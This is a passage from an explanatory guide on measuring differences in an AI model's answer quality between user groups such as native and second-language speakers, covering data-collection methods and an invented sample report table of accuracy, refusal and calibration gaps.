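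Accuracy for the users the software didn't flag is just under 90%, so the 15-point gap appears to be about 7 points. The error can also exaggerate the gap. The least fluent writers are the easiest to flag, and if they get the worst answers, the flagged group will look worse off than second-language speakers really are. Secretly inferring someone's ethnicity or religion is also an intrusion, even if the guess is right.

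Paid volunteers are the most dependable source of data. Researchers can ask them about themselves, give every group the same tasks and check the answers against a key. The main drawback is the cost of paying for their time. Detecting a five-point gap could take about 360 people per group with four tasks each. At 35 to 40 minutes per person, as in the study by Seshadri and colleagues, that is 210 to 240 hours per group. Panels also miss people who don't sign up for online studies.

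A company can instead invite its users to describe themselves in an optional survey. This is cheap and links users' traits to questions they really asked, but those who respond may differ from those who don't. The company should keep the survey responses out of the assistant's prompts and memory, because cues about a user's identity can change the assistant's answers and so create the gap the company wants to measure.

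Data donation gives outside researchers real conversations that the company hasn't selected. Users download their chat histories and share them with the researchers, along with a short questionnaire about themselves. Donors may leave out embarrassing chats about health or money, which are often the ones where a wrong answer matters most. Conversations can also contain private details about other people, which researchers have to remove before anyone marks the answers.

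The least intrusive method uses area-level data, such as census figures for the user's district. Suppose an assistant's accuracy is 88.5% in a district where 10% of people are second-language speakers and 84% in one where 40% are. If the assistant serves each group equally well in both districts, these figures imply accuracy of 90% for native speakers and 75% for second-language speakers. But the same figures could arise without any difference between the language groups if a poor phone network in the second district cut off everyone's messages. Area-level data can suggest where to look for a gap but can't establish which people are affected.

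These methods work best together. A developer could use a panel to measure the gap on fixed questions, and use donated conversations to learn what each group asks. The optional survey would show how often software that guesses users' traits is wrong, so analysts could correct for its errors.

### A specimen report

A report on group results should also describe the test, including at least the model version, the date, how the evaluator recruited people, who marked the answers and how many groups the evaluator tested in total. It should describe the setting too, because this can affect the results. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests when Anthropic tested it without a system prompt (the standing instructions that an app gives a model), and to 99.53% on Claude.ai, which supplies such instructions. In Anthropic's health tests, Claude Opus 5 took over whenever safety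 software blocked Fable 5.1. If such blocks were more common in some languages, speakers of those languages would get answers from a different model more often, so the report should include how often this happened in each group.

The following table is an invented example. Each person asked one question, and percentages are shares of all questions unless otherwise noted. The last column gives the decision each figure informs.

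| Measure | Native speakers | Second-language speakers | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 2,000 | 900 | Whether to act on the results or collect more data |
| Correct answers (95% interval) | 86% (84.5–87.5%) | 76% (73.2–78.8%) | Whether the assistant is good enough for this group |
| Wrong answers | 10% | 17% | Whether errors are too common for risky subjects |
| Refusals | 4% | 7% | Whether to change when the assistant declines |
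| Calibration error | 4 points | 11 points | Whether to show users its confidence |
| Coverage with at most 5% errors among answers given | 78% | 41% | How many staff must handle the remaining questions |
| Accepted errors | 5% | 12% | Whether users need more help with checking answers |
| Raw gap in correct answers (95% interval) | – | 10 points (6.8–13.2) | How urgently this group needs better service |
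| Gap with the same mix of questions (95% interval) | – | 5.6 points (2.6–8.6) | Whether to look for a fault in how the assistant answers this group |

In this example, second-language speakers ask more complicated questions, which accounts for 4.4 points of the 10-point gap. The remaining 5.6 points come from worse answers to questions of the same type, and the developer would need to find out why.

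Accepted errors are 2.4 times as common for second-language speakers, partly because they accept a larger share of the wrong answers they get. Links to reliable sources in their own language would be a safer way to help them check answers than showing the assistant's confidence, which is off by 11 points on average for this group. Showing confidence could become a good remedy once the developer corrects it.
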